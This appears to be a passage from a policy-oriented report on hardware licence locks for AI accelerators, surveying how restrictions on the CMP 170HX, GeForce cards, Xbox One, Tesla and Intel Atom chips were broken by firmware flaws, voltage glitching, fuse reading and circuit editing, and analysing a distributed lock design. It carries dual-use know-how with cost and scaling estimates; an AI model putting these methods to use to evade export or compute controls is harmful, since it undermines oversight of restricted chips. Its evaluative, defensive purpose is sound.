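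The signatures did not stop Pry because the code came from Nvidia and its signature was valid. The attack worked without a signing key, without a debugging connection and without opening the card.

The fuses didn't prevent the attack either. The chip has registers, small rewritable stores inside the processor, whose contents can override the fuses. The host computer normally can't write to these registers, but code with full privileges on the coprocessor can change that rule, and the attack used the flaw to do so. The fuses were unchanged and still marked the chip as a mining card, but it now behaved more like an A100. A fuse makes a restriction permanent only if the circuits take the setting directly from the fuse and nothing can override it.

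### What the unlock restored

| Feature | As sold | After the software unlock |
|---|---|---|
| Usable memory | 8 or 10 GB | Often 32 to 40 GB, and 64 or 80 GB on some cards |
| 32-bit arithmetic | 0.39 trillion operations a second | Probably about 12 trillion |
| Link to the host computer | About 1 GB a second | Probably about 2 GB a second |
| Fast links between cards | Off | Still off |
| Memory error correction | Off | Still off |

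The memory figures vary because the chips differ. Pry wrote different values to every address of an 80 GB configuration and read them back, which showed that the memory was physically there. But Nvidia may have disabled part of a particular card's memory because it was faulty, and the buyer cannot tell in advance. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX Prices Surge Past $1,000* put the more reliable capacity at 32 to 40 GB.

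The published figures for arithmetic speed contradict each other. King of Computer Media reports a 31-fold increase, from 0.39 to 94 trillion operations a second, but a 31-fold increase would give about 12 trillion. The lower number is much more plausible. The card has 70 working processing blocks against the A100's 108, and an A100 performs 19.5 trillion operations a second, so a fully unlocked card should reach about 12.6 trillion.

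Accounts also disagree about the card's PCIe link to the host computer. A PCIe link has up to 16 parallel lanes, and each generation roughly doubles the speed of a lane. Tom's Hardware reports that the unlock took the card from four first-generation lanes to four second-generation lanes. King of Computer Media says it went from one first-generation lane to 16 second-generation lanes. However, it also gives the original speed as 1 GB a second, which is the speed of four first-generation lanes, and says the card cannot use 16 lanes until someone solders on components that Nvidia left off the circuit board. So software alone probably doubled the speed from 1 to 2 GB a second. Soldering could raise it to about 8 GB a second, compared with about 32 for an A100.

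The missing components were the crudest of Nvidia's restrictions, and no download can replace them. An owner who wants the extra lanes has to modify each card by hand, so the attack is per-chip rather than scalable. A licence lock can't use this method, because the chip needs all its parts to run at full speed when its licence is valid.

The software also did not restore the fast links between cards, which matter most to anyone building a large training cluster. Pry reported no known method for getting past the remaining limits, but did not claim that they were unbreakable. By November another researcher had got past some of them by interfering with the card's power supply, a type of physical attack covered in the next section.

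The unlocked cards were useful enough for people to pay for them, even with slow links. *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*, a user's post on Nvidia's developer forum, gives benchmarks of language and image models on eight rented cards, each unlocked to 64 GB but with its host link still running at the original 1 GB a second.

The second-hand price shows how much buyers valued the restricted functions. It was about $250 before news of the unlock and over $1,000 after, according to Tom's Hardware. By November an 8 GB card cost about $2,500, according to the site's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack*. A worldwide shortage of memory chips was also raising prices, so the unlock probably doesn't account for the whole increase. For comparison, an A100 with 40 GB started at around $3,500.

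In early August, the cards were selling in China for 3,000 to 4,000 yuan, roughly $400 to $550. The United States has restricted exports of the A100 to China since 2022. The unlock therefore gave buyers there A100 silicon, with much of its memory and part of its speed, for a small fraction of the price of a used A100. Some sellers also seem to have used news of the unlock to charge more for cards that were still locked, or that nobody could unlock.

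### From one mining card to three generations

Pry's flaw extended beyond mining cards to Nvidia's consumer products, because they use the same kind of coprocessor, running related firmware. Nvidia had imposed a different restriction on GeForce cards, halving the speed of some matrix calculations used in AI, those that multiply 16-bit numbers and keep the running total in 32 bits. Nvidia's professional cards from the RTX 20 and RTX 30 generations have no such limit. By late October 2026, volunteers had used the flaw to remove the limit from consumer cards in the RTX 20, 30 and 40 series.

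Practical gains were smaller than the headline figure. The peak rate of an RTX 4090 doubled, from about 166 to 332 trillion operations a second, but matrix multiplication ran only 12% to 34% faster in one owner's benchmark. On RTX 30 cards, language models processed prompts 14% to 36% faster but generated answers at about the same speed as before, because generation speed depends mainly on memory speed.

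The first versions of the unlock worked mainly on Linux and required the owner to install a software module by hand. A later program runs from a USB stick before Windows loads. When Tom's Hardware described it in *Open-source USB tool unlocks Nvidia's half-speed GPU AI limiter on Windows*, its developers and users had confirmed that it worked on 15 models. The article attributes the speed of the work partly to AI tools. The GeForce unlock disappears when the card loses power, so the owner has to apply it again at every start, but a data centre could quickly automate this.

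Nobody has yet demonstrated the break on Nvidia's newer designs. The USB program does not support the RTX 50 series, which uses the Blackwell design, and its developers said those cards had "a lot more security" than they had expected. The developer of the original GeForce unlock called both Blackwell and Hopper, the H100's design, out of scope for this approach. Neither remark shows that the newer chips are safe from a similar flaw, and Pry's paper warns that the H100 and Blackwell rely heavily on the same kind of privileged firmware to protect cloud customers' data.

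The consequences for older chips are more certain. The A100 has few restrictions to remove, but it uses the silicon on which Pry demonstrated the attack. If Nvidia added a licence check to A100s through a firmware update, as Petrie proposed for chips already sold, an owner could probably use the flaw to gain at least as much privilege as the code enforcing the licence. The owner could then interfere with the meter or the halt, even if the regulator had signed the licences securely.

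Comptoir du Hardware's *Des moddeurs lèvent une limitation des Tensor Cores* (2026) noted on 26 October that Nvidia had not officially explained why the GeForce limit exists. The researcher behind the power-supply attack on the CMP 170HX says she told Nvidia about it before publishing. Nvidia had not commented publicly when IlSoftware.it's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX, una modifica sblocca 80 GB di memoria HBM* covered the attack.

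### AMD's BC-250

Owners of AMD's BC-250 could turn on its disabled graphics units without finding a flaw. ASRock, a Taiwanese manufacturer, sold the BC-250 as a mining board. Its chip is related to the one in the PlayStation 5 and has 40 graphics units, but only 24 were active when the board shipped. Used boards started appearing on eBay in late 2025 for well under $150, and hobbyists turned them into small gaming computers. Tom's Hardware's *ASRock BC-250 used for Steam Machine duty gains third-party hack* reported that someone then published a patch that turned on all 40 units, more than a standard PlayStation 5 uses.

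The BC-250 patch modifies the driver. The setting that kept the extra units off was in registers that the host computer could write to, so the modified driver only had to write a different value. This made the restriction closer to a default setting than to a lock. On the CMP 170HX, the host could not write to the equivalent registers, so someone first had to find a flaw in the coprocessor's firmware.

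AMD may never have intended the lock to stop anyone. Makers often switch off part of a chip because it is defective, and they have little reason to prevent a hobbyist from turning bad circuits back on. Owners of AMD's old Phenom II and Athlon II processors could sometimes recover disabled cores by changing a setting in much the same way. But the board shows that a lock is easy to break when its last step is unprotected, and Petrie said less about that step than about any other part of a licence scheme.

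### The 2022 theft from Nvidia

In February 2022 a group calling itself Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network. Nvidia confirmed on 1 March that the intruders had taken employee passwords and proprietary information and had started to publish it. The mining limiter was one of the group's grievances, and the group demanded that Nvidia remove it. The hackers also claimed to have a custom driver that would remove the limiter, according to Decrypt's *Nvidia Hackers Are Selling Ethereum GPU Mining Workaround*.

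The group was trying to sell this driver, which is a reason to doubt the claim. An update to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's RTX 30-series ethereum mining limiter might've just gone up in smoke* reported that a program advertised around the same time as an unlocker for the limiter installed malware. Claims to have broken a lock can be false, and owners who want a lock removed are easy targets for such scams.

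The stolen files included two of Nvidia's certificates for signing Windows software. Both had expired, but criminals used them to sign malware. Windows still accepted drivers signed with certain old certificates, without enforcing the expiry dates, because a lot of old hardware would otherwise have stopped working.

These certificates are separate from the keys that Nvidia's chips use to check firmware, and there is no public evidence that the thieves obtained the firmware signing key. Petrie had worried that someone might steal a maker's firmware key, and the break-in makes that worry look reasonable.

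### Why old flaws stay useful

None of these attacks broke the mathematics of a digital signature. The common signature schemes are short and public, and specialists have been trying to break them for decades. The firmware around them is long, mostly secret, and different with every release, so it gets far less scrutiny and has many more places for mistakes. Running less code with full privileges and getting more outside review of it might have protected the CMP 170HX, but a longer key would not have. Pry recommended that buyers who share hardware with strangers ask makers for a security analysis that covers copying done by separate hardware, the kind of operation that hid this flaw.

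As with Petrie's licensing firmware, a maker can fix a flaw in the next release, but an owner can decline to install that release. The flaw lets the owner use the whole chip, and the price of the CMP 170HX suggests that buyers will pay extra for a chip with such a flaw.

A recent Nvidia driver stopped a popular tool from raising the power limit on RTX 50 cards, Nvidia's latest consumer line. The tool had let an RTX 5090 draw up to 125 watts more than Nvidia allows. TecnoAndroid's *NVIDIA blocca l'overclock spinto delle GeForce RTX 50* explains that owners who want the extra power can stay on the older driver. It is unclear whether Nvidia blocked the tool on purpose, and a trial version of a rival tool still worked after the update.

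Owners do not always need to refuse updates, because they can also find a flawed release and load it if the chip still accepts it. The USB program for GeForce cards relies on this. It rebuilds the vulnerable files from a driver package that Nvidia offers for public download, and contains no Nvidia firmware itself. Even if Nvidia removed that package, existing copies would still carry valid signatures.

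The owner can therefore choose the weakest release the chip will run. As an illustration, if each new release had a 5% chance of containing a flaw that defeats the lock, the chance of at least one such flaw in 20 releases would be about 64%. Rollback protection rules out a flawed release only once the chip has moved past it.

Refusing licences to chips that have not updated would do little on a chip built like the CMP 170HX. The code that applied its restrictions ran on the same coprocessor, with the same privileges, as the code that contained the mistake, so the chip lacked the separation that CNAS wanted a security module to have.

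Graphics cards are an imperfect guide to data-centre accelerators. Millions of people own a GeForce card, and some of them experiment on it for fun. Far fewer people have an H100, and a company caught disabling a lock required by law would risk penalties. But volunteers removed Nvidia's restrictions in their spare time, for cards worth a few hundred or a few thousand dollars, and a firm with a warehouse of accelerators could hire a team to do the same.

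The long life of some of these locks is also weak evidence that they were secure. The CMP 170HX stayed largely locked for five years, but for much of that time it was a cheap leftover from a cryptocurrency-mining boom that had ended, and the software unlock arrived when memory was scarce and AI users wanted the card. The mining limiter is the better comparison, because miners had a reason to remove it from the day the cards with it went on sale. They recovered about two-fifths of the lost speed within six months and all of it in a little over a year.

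## Fault injection, side channels and circuit editing

Pry's software left some of the CMP 170HX's restrictions in place. In November 2026 a researcher who publishes as Kate removed more of them with a small circuit board soldered to the card. The board briefly disturbed the power supply while the chip was starting, which let her blow fuses that Nvidia had locked. Kate (2026), in *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card*, calls the result "effectively an A100-80G", meaning the A100 with 80 GB of memory.

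Kate used fault injection, which causes errors in a chip's operation, such as in the check that protects a lock. Side channels and probing reveal a secret, such as a key, which the owner can then use. Circuit editing changes the lock by cutting or joining wires inside the chip. The choice of attack depends on how the lock works. A licence check that uses only a public key holds no secret worth reading, but an owner can still try to make it give the wrong result or remove it by editing the circuit.

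### Making a check fail

A chip's circuits work in step with a clock, and each signal has to arrive before the next tick. Signals travel more slowly when the supply voltage falls, so a brief drop can make some arrive late. The chip then records a wrong value and may skip an instruction or read a 1 as a 0. Firmware that checks a licence contains an instruction that amounts to "if the signature is invalid, stop". If the chip skips that instruction, it accepts a forged licence, however strong the signature scheme is.

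Most faults are useless, because they crash the chip or change something unimportant. *Jailbreaking an Electric Vehicle in 2023* (Werling, Kühnapfel and colleagues, 2023) explains that the attacker has to find out when the check happens and what size of disturbance works, and must retry quickly after each failure. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) also list the risk of damaging the hardware. But the equipment can be cheap. Tom's Hardware put the price of the microcontroller on Kate's board at $8. Her method, voltage glitching, needs access to the circuit board but not the inside of the chip. A laser is more expensive, and the attacker has to open the chip's package to use it, but it can disturb one small part of the chip without affecting the rest.

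Designers can add glitch detectors, which reset the chip if the supply voltage changes abnormally. They can also insert random delays to make the timing of the check unpredictable, and repeat the check so that a single fault is not enough to bypass it.

Microsoft used most of these defences in the Xbox One, a games console launched in 2013. Microsoft expected owners to attack the console physically. Most of the console's software could be replaced, and breaking one version did not help an attacker break the next. The start-up program could not be replaced, because its code, about 19 kilobytes, was fixed in the silicon. *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), a conference talk by the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen, lists fault-tolerant code, random pauses, repeated checks and detection of irregular power among the program's defences. Gaasedelen was the first to publicly break the program, more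 than twelve years after the launch.

The CyberSec Guru's *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years* says Gaasedelen had never glitched hardware before he started in early 2024. About half of the roughly 300,000 instructions the start-up program ran were random pauses. Fuses had also switched off the console's diagnostic signals. He measured the chip's power use to work out what it was doing, then used a glitch to turn the diagnostic signals back on.

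The finished attack uses two glitches in one start-up. One prevents the program from turning on its memory protection, and the other diverts it into code that Gaasedelen supplied. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* gives each glitch a success rate of about 1%, so both succeed about once in 10,000 starts, and finding the right settings took millions of test starts. A successful attack gives full control before the console has checked any signature and exposes the firmware Microsoft had encrypted. Microsoft cannot repair the affected consoles because the weakness is in the silicon.

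Repeating a check can make a glitch attack much slower. If a glitch beats one check with probability *p*, and the checks are independent, beating *k* of them in one start takes about 1/*p*^*k* tries on average. The CyberSec Guru reports that the Xbox attack succeeds within 1 to 30 minutes, which implies at least five tries a second. At five tries a second and a 1% chance of beating each check, an attacker would need on average about half an hour to beat two checks, a little over two days to beat three and about 230 days to beat four.

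This calculation assumes that a failed attempt only forces a restart. A chip could limit the number of failed starts, but an attack would be hard to distinguish from a faulty power supply, and an honest owner could lose a working accelerator. The calculation also leaves out the time needed to find the right settings. An attacker who can see when one glitch has worked can tune each glitch separately, which is why it mattered that Gaasedelen had got the diagnostic signals back.

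The break applies only to the 2013 model. Microsoft had turned on glitch monitors by the end of 2014, and later models have a second security core. Gaasedelen suspects that an attacker could glitch the logic that reads the monitors, but he has not shown this.

Repeated checks have also failed on smaller chips. In 2020 Olivier Hériveaux, of the security laboratory Ledger Donjon, used a single laser fault to read a secret from a memory chip designed to protect it. The manufacturer replaced the chip with a model that makes two security checks. *Defeating a Secure Element with Multiple Laser Fault Injections* (Hériveaux, 2021) describes bypassing both checks during one command.

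Mathematical proof can establish how many faults a design withstands. CEA-List's *Analyzing robustness of secure systems against fault injection attacks in processor microarchitecture* reports a proof that the secure processor in OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust, is robust to one injected fault. It also reports a previously unknown weakness and confirms that the designers' repair fixed it. These results are directly useful for AI chips because Petrie and colleagues have recommended OpenTitan as a basis for the processor that would enforce rules on them. But the proof covers only one fault, and Gaasedelen and Hériveaux each used two.

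### What a successful glitch leaves behind

Some glitches help the owner only until the next restart, while others change the chip permanently. Werling and colleagues' attack on a Tesla is mainly of the first kind. Tesla builds some features into every car and enables them in software when the customer pays. The car's entertainment computer has an AMD processor whose root of trust is a small security processor. The researchers glitched the check that a key belongs to AMD, so the security processor accepted their altered key and they could run their own software on the computer.

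AMD had already fixed two software flaws in this security processor, but no update could remove the new weakness. Werling said the attack needed a soldering iron, some background in electronics and about $100 of extra hardware, according to *Tesla Jailbreak Unlocks Theft of In-Car Paid Features* (2023).

The glitch has to succeed every time the entertainment computer starts, but the paid features are settings in a separate controller and persist through restarts. The only paid feature that the team tried to unlock in its demonstration was the heated rear seats. This worked because the car's version of the controller accepted unsigned changes to that setting. Tesla told the team that it had required a signature since release 2022.44, so an owner with full control of the entertainment computer now also needs a flaw in the controller to change the setting.

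Separating the controller from the entertainment computer helped Tesla as CNAS hoped a separate security module would help on an AI chip. But a glitch on an accelerator could be useful even if its effect ended at a restart, because a data centre may run a chip for months without one. If an owner made a licence check accept a forgery, the benefit would last as long as the forged allowance. Petrie's rule that the allowance must be reasonable would limit the damage, unless the same glitch also skipped that rule.

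Kate's glitch made the A100's fuses writable, which let her remove restrictions permanently. In a safe design, blowing more fuses can only add restrictions, but TechRadar quotes her as saying that on the A100's silicon an operator can "relax restrictions by blowing more fuses". Nvidia cannot repair the cards already sold.

Petrie's design uses fuses safely, because an owner who could blow them at will would only use up licences and make the chip refuse older firmware. The greater danger is that the chip misreads the fuses. Kate's post lists a fault in which the chip senses every fuse as zero. On a chip with Petrie's licence record, this would make every old licence look unused until the next restart. A designer could guard against it by blowing a few fuses at the factory and making the chip halt whenever it reads them as zero.

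Tom's Hardware reports that nine of Kate's ten cards had 80 GB of working memory and the tenth had 64 GB. The unlocked cards have 120 to 126 working processing blocks, more than an A100 has. In a benchmark of 16-bit arithmetic, an unlocked card ran at 85.9 trillion operations a second, compared with about 72.5 trillion for an A100. This single test did not use the specialised matrix circuits that do most AI work. Kate has not tested memory error correction. Her post shows two cards reporting a fast link between them, but TechRadar says the link still needs work on the circuit board.

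This is the closest public case to a physical attack on a data-centre accelerator's lock, though the lock was on a mining card. There is no publicly known physical break of secure boot on the H100 or on newer Nvidia data-centre chips.

Glitching had already defeated another Nvidia chip, the Tegra X2, which is used in Tesla's Autopilot and in Mercedes-Benz entertainment systems. In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) bypassed all of its boot security. They wrote that vendors still seemed to forget countermeasures, although voltage glitching had been known since the early 2000s. Nvidia released both the Tegra X2 and the A100 before that paper appeared, so neither case shows how well Nvidia's later chips resist glitches.

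### Reading a secret

A chip's power use can reveal the data it is handling. Suppose a program works through a private key one bit at a time and does an extra multiplication whenever the bit is 1. The steps for the 1s take longer, so anyone with a recording of the chip's power use can read off the key. Constant-time code avoids this by taking the same steps whatever the key is. But handling a 1 still uses a slightly different amount of power from handling a 0, and an attacker can detect the difference by averaging thousands of recordings.

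Masking hides these smaller differences. The chip splits each secret bit *s* into a random bit *r* and the combination *s* ⊕ *r*, which is 1 when exactly one of *s* and *r* is 1. Each half alone is random, so the power used to handle it reveals nothing about *s*. An attacker has to combine measurements of both halves, which takes many more recordings. Masking requires a larger circuit and a constant supply of random numbers.

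*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* points out that a lock that checks licences with a public key has no secret to extract. Ansari's doubt about finding room for masking in very small lock circuits therefore matters less for such a lock. The lock still needs glitch detectors, and power measurements can still help an attacker decide when to glitch it, as they did for Gaasedelen with the Xbox.

Accelerators do contain other secrets, such as the private key for attestation and the key that decrypts Nvidia's encrypted firmware. An attacker who has opened the package can place fine probes on internal wires and read such a key as it passes. Some security chips have a mesh of wires over the top that detects cutting or drilling, but an attacker may be able to avoid it by reaching the wires from the back of the chip.

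Keys kept in fuses are open to a slower attack, because a blown fuse looks different from an intact one under an electron microscope. The difference is harder to see in antifuses, which start to conduct when blown. The security company IOActive examined the RP2350, a small microcontroller that keeps the key to its encrypted firmware in one-time memory. An attacker must extract this key to decrypt the firmware (IOActive, 2025). IOActive's *New Academic Paper* (2025) described reading secrets out of antifuses with a focused ion beam, which engineers also use to edit circuits. The antifuses were in a chip made with 40-nanometre technology, which is much coarser than an AI accelerator's.

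Intel encrypts each chip's unique secret keys before writing them into the fuses, so someone who reads the fuses under a microscope gets only scrambled data. *Last barrier destroyed*, by PT SWARM, the research team of the security company Positive Technologies, describes how the team got past this protection on two generations of Intel's low-power Atom processors. The key that encrypts the fuses is the same in every chip of a generation.

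The team got the scrambled data by using a voltage fault to return a chip from debugging mode to normal operation while keeping the changes made during debugging. The chip's own voltage regulator produced the fault, so the attack needed no soldering or external power equipment.

The team then needed the shared key. Intel kept it in special storage that the firmware could not read, but a design mistake let the firmware overwrite part of the key while leaving the rest in place. The team could therefore work out the key one byte at a time. For a 16-byte key, this takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, compared with up to 2¹²⁸ for guessing the whole key at once.

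PT SWARM published the shared keys for both generations. Anyone who reads the fuses of another chip from either generation can now decrypt their contents and could use them to impersonate that chip to a remote service. Intel cannot fix this with an update. According to PT SWARM, newer Intel chips have the same storage mistake, but an attacker would first have to find a way to run code inside the chip's management processor. The team thought Intel's security model was sound and blamed its implementation, suspecting that the firmware developers had misunderstood what the encryption hardware could do.

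### Changing the circuit

An owner could use a focused ion beam to disconnect a lock, or to connect the wire that signals "licence valid" permanently to the supply voltage. This requires no key or software flaw, and the change persists through restarts. But the owner needs a specialised laboratory, a good map of the circuit and spare chips, because learning the technique ruins some.

Petrie argues that circuit editing is harder on modern chips because features made with technology below 7 nanometres are smaller than most common ion-beam tools can resolve. He also suggests placing the lock's transistors right next to the ones that do useful work, so an edit risks breaking the chip. His argument holds for edits to the transistors themselves, but the wires in a chip's upper layers are much wider, and an owner might find the right signal there. Designers could respond by keeping critical signals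 in the finest layers and having several circuits check them.

There is no documented case of an owner editing the lock on an AI accelerator. Someone who managed it once would still have to repeat the edit on every chip. If each edit took a machine one day, ten machines would need 1,000 days to convert 10,000 accelerators, not counting any chips ruined in the process.

### Do physical attacks scale?

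The estimate above supports Ansari's view that laboratory attacks do not scale, at least for circuit editing. For the other attacks, it helps to separate one-time work from the work needed for each further device.

| Attack | Work needed once | Work on each further device |
|---|---|---|
| Mining card with A100 silicon | Finding the weakness and designing the board | Soldering and tuning, which take 1 to 48 hours; the unlock is then permanent |
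| Xbox One, 2013 model | About two years of research and millions of test starts | Soldering, then a wait of 1 to 30 minutes at every start |
| Tesla entertainment computer | Finding the moment when the computer checks the key | Soldering, then a glitch at every start |
| Two generations of Intel Atom processors | Extracting the shared key | Reading the chip's encrypted fuses |

All four need some work on each device, but that work may cost little compared with what an accelerator is worth. If a company unlocked 10,000 cards, 100 at a time, the job would take between 4 and 200 days at Kate's speeds. If each card needed ten hours of a technician's time at $100 an hour, the labour would cost $10 million. Kate's cards stand in for an A100 that sells for around $20,000, so 10,000 A100s would be worth up to $200 million. Unlocking newer, more expensive chips would offer a larger reward.

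This estimate is uncertain because it is unclear how reliably someone could repeat the work. Ken Ashe, an analyst quoted by TechRadar, argued that one success is a hack, while ten repeatable cards would be infrastructure. Kate has worked on ten, but the wide range in hours suggests that some were much harder than others. AI may also be reducing the skill needed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra designed Kate's circuit board, and Gaasedelen used AI to build the simulations in which he tested his ideas.

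A glitch that the owner must repeat at every start is more a nuisance than a barrier. Werling and colleagues noted that a small permanent add-on board could repeat it automatically. A half-hour wait at each start would matter little to a data centre that restarts its machines a few times a year. However, an inspector could easily see the boards, and the owner would have to install one on every accelerator.

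Sharing a secret across many chips can greatly reduce the work an attacker must do on each one. If every chip of a model checked licences with the same key that issuers used to sign them, an owner who extracted it from one chip could forge licences for all of them. Petrie recommends using public keys or a different secret for each chip. Intel gave each chip its own secrets but protected them all with one shared key, so PT SWARM had to extract that key only once per generation, although an attacker must still read each chip's fuses individually.

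Firmware encryption has a similar weakness that is harder to avoid. A maker usually sends the same encrypted file to every chip of a model, so every chip must be able to decrypt it. Bittner and colleagues' glitch on the Tegra X2 yielded the decryption keys for later stages of start-up, and Gaasedelen's glitch let him decrypt the Xbox's firmware. Anyone with the decrypted code can search it for programming mistakes. If they find one they can exploit without opening the chip, the physical attack on one device has produced a software attack on all of them, like the one Pry found in Nvidia's mining card. A lock that uses secret code should therefore remain secure even if the code is published. Petrie's plan to invite outside researchers to examine the firmware, and to pay them for finding flaws, would test this before owners did.

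## Spreading the lock through the chip

A firmware lock decides in one place whether the chip may run, so an owner who corrupts that decision controls the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, September 2025) describes a design that makes the decision separately in thousands of places in the chip's circuits. A designer would copy a small circuit, called the security block, throughout the chip. Each copy would control logic the chip needs to work, and each would need its own approval.

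The attacker Petrie had in mind was a secret non-governmental project with about $1 billion and substantial hardware expertise, trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Spread over 10,000 chips, that budget comes to $100,000 each, more than an accelerator usually costs. His more ambitious goal was to resist a state openly attacking chips in its possession.

### What one block does

Approval goes round a loop between the block and an authoriser, which could be a regulator or a group of governments.

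1. The block generates a nonce, here a random number of 128 bits. A small controller on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks.
2. The owner passes the nonces to the authoriser, which signs the ones it approves. Each signed approval is a licence.
3. The owner returns the licences to the chip. Each block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits, and checks that the licence matches the nonce it generated.
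4. If the licence is valid, the block adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
5. The allowance falls by one each time the block does its piece of work. At zero, the block stops working.

The work should be simple and unavoidable. Petrie suggests addition, or switching a packet of data left or right based on the first bit of its address. A designer can choose places where signals arrive well before the next clock tick, so that the extra circuitry doesn't slow the chip.

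The design accounts for the owner having access to the controller and everything outside the chip. Altering a licence invalidates its signature, and withholding one only brings the halt closer.

Each block stops working when its allowance runs out, unless it receives a new licence. The scheme has no "off" message because a smuggled chip may be in a shielded room, in a country unknown to officials, where no message could reach it. Cutting the power doesn't help the owner, because the allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. Starting at zero also avoids the fuse shortage in Petrie's firmware scheme, but it means every block needs a new licence after each restart.

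In the main version, the factory fixes the public key in mask ROM, memory whose contents are part of the chip's physical pattern. The matching private key stays with the authoriser, so the block has no secret to steal. Using mask ROM also prevents anyone from loading the wrong key after manufacture, by accident or on purpose.

The drawback is that nobody can replace the key. If someone stole the private key, every chip with the matching public key would permanently accept forged licences, whereas a firmware lock could be updated. Petrie suggests splitting the private key among several parties, as in his firmware scheme, and using different keys for different batches of chips.

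A random nonce also has a weakness because it doesn't show which chip produced it. As Petrie describes the main version, a licence is valid for one nonce and isn't tied to a particular chip, so a company with approved accelerators could submit nonces from smuggled ones as its own. The authoriser could limit how many licences each customer gets, but a customer who left some approved chips switched off could use their licences on smuggled chips. If every block had a fixed ID, the authoriser could sign the ID and the nonce together, and the block would reject a licence issued for another chip. Petrie uses block IDs only in a variant without random numbers.

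### Transistors, nonces and traffic

Petrie allows fewer than 40,000 transistors per block, almost all of them for checking signatures. He based the figure on a circuit in *A Hardware Processor Supporting Elliptic Curve Cryptography for Less than 9 kGEs* (Wenger and Hutter, 2011), which fits the necessary arithmetic into the area of 8,958 simple logic gates, or about 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The random number generator needs about 70 more. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks of 40,000 would use 0.5% of them.

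The borrowed circuit uses a 163-bit elliptic curve, which is weaker than a lock on every chip should have. Finding the private key takes roughly 2⁸¹ steps, while designers now usually aim for 2¹²⁸, which needs a curve of about 256 bits. *Low-Resource Hardware Design of an Elliptic Curve Processor for Contactless Devices* (Wenger, Feldhofer and Felber, 2010) describes a processor that needs 11,686 gates, or about 47,000 transistors, for signatures on a 192-bit curve. A 256-bit version would therefore probably exceed Petrie's budget. Even at 100,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would use only 1.25% of an H100's transistors.

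Wenger and Hutter's circuit is fast enough to check signatures. Its main operation takes 285,000 clock cycles, and each check needs about two of these operations. At 170 million cycles a second, a tenth of an accelerator's usual clock speed, a check would take about 3 milliseconds.

The nonces have to be unpredictable and must not repeat, or an owner could reuse an old licence. Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce matches one already licensed at about 10⁻²⁵. The calculation assumes a million chips and two licences per block per day for five years. His footnote gives 1,000 blocks per chip, but his total of 36 trillion licences requires 10,000:

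10⁴ blocks × 10⁶ chips × 2 licences a day × 1,825 days ≈ 3.65 × 10¹³

Dividing by the 2¹²⁸ possible nonces gives 1.1 × 10⁻²⁵. Owners could draw nonces repeatedly in the hope of a match, but if all 10 billion blocks drew a new nonce every second for a year, the chance of even one match would be about 1 in 30 million.

The traffic is a more awkward problem. Petrie estimates that a chip would send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces each time, which he notes could worry the operators of isolated data centres. His estimate fits a chip with roughly 1,000 blocks. With 10,000 blocks, the nonces would take up 160 kilobytes, and a data centre with 10,000 chips would send out 3.2 gigabytes a day if each block needed two licences a day. An operator can't distinguish random numbers from encrypted data, so somebody would have to establish that the chips weren't leaking the operator's files in place of nonces.

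The authoriser would also have to produce 20 billion signatures a day for a million chips, or about 230,000 a second. A few ordinary servers could do this, but the signing key would be in constant use on networked machines, where it is easier to steal. One signature could cover many nonces, which would reduce the load but complicate each block's check.

### Blocks without random numbers or signatures

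Petrie recommends putting several kinds of block on each chip, so that one wrong assumption does not unlock everything. He sketches three alternatives to the main version.

One design replaces the random number with a block ID and a counter in antifuses. Daily licences for five years would take about 2,000 antifuse bits per block, or 20 million on a chip with 10,000 blocks. Writing an antifuse requires a high voltage, which several blocks would probably get from a shared source. Petrie notes that an owner might disable that source. The counter would then stop advancing, and an old licence would work again. A block could prevent this by checking that the counter had advanced before adding to the allowance.

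Another alternative replaces the public key with a shared secret key and AES, a standard cipher, in case quantum computers or new mathematics break public-key signatures. The block then contains a secret that an owner might extract, and the authoriser needs a copy of every key. If each block has a different key, extracting one doesn't unlock the others.

The last alternative uses no cryptography. The factory writes 10,000 random bits into each block and gives the authoriser a copy. The block's nonce selects 50 positions, and a valid licence consists of the bits at those positions. To use up fewer bits, the block would request a licence once a month instead of once a day.

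Banks do something similar when they ask customers for the second, third and sixth letters of a password. *Give Me Letters 2, 3 and 6!* (Aspinall and Just, 2013) found that the best attack on these partial passwords combined recordings of earlier answers with guesses based on which passwords are common. Guessing common values doesn't help against random bits, but recording still works because the owner carries every licence to the chip and can copy it.

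Petrie allows for 100 licences over five years. Each reveals 50 bits, so the owner learns at most 5,000 of the 10,000 bits. A new nonce would then require about 25 bits that the owner doesn't know, which have 2²⁵, or 33.6 million, possible combinations. At one second per guess, trying them all would take just over a year.

That estimate assumes the nonce stays fixed while the owner guesses. Petrie does not consider an owner who requests a fresh nonce for each guess, so the following calculation is not in his paper. The owner has a one-in-two chance of knowing each requested bit, and a random guess at an unknown bit is right half the time. The probability of getting each bit right is ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾. The chance of getting all 50 right is (¾)⁵⁰, about 5.7 in 10 million, so a success takes 1.77 million tries on average. If generating a nonce and checking an answer each take a second, that is 41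 days for one block.

Fresh nonces help the owner because some happen to require mostly bits the owner already knows. Petrie's own estimate assumes that the block also accepts repeated guesses at the same nonce, which would make the lock far weaker. An owner could then wait for an unusually easy nonce and try every remaining possibility, which would take about an hour and a half on average. The block therefore has to discard its nonce after one wrong answer.

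The result also depends heavily on how much of the secret the owner has seen. Petrie's figure of half is a worst case in which no licence repeats a bit. If the nonce picks positions at random, some bits repeat and the owner learns less. The table assumes one guess per nonce and two seconds per guess.

| Secret bits per block | Licences recorded | Share of the secret known | Average time to guess one licence |
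|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100, no bit repeated | 50% | 41 days |
| 10,000 | 100, random positions | 39% | 4.3 years |
| 10,000 | 60, random positions | 26% | About 700 years |
| 20,000 | 100, no bit repeated | 25% | About 1,000 years |

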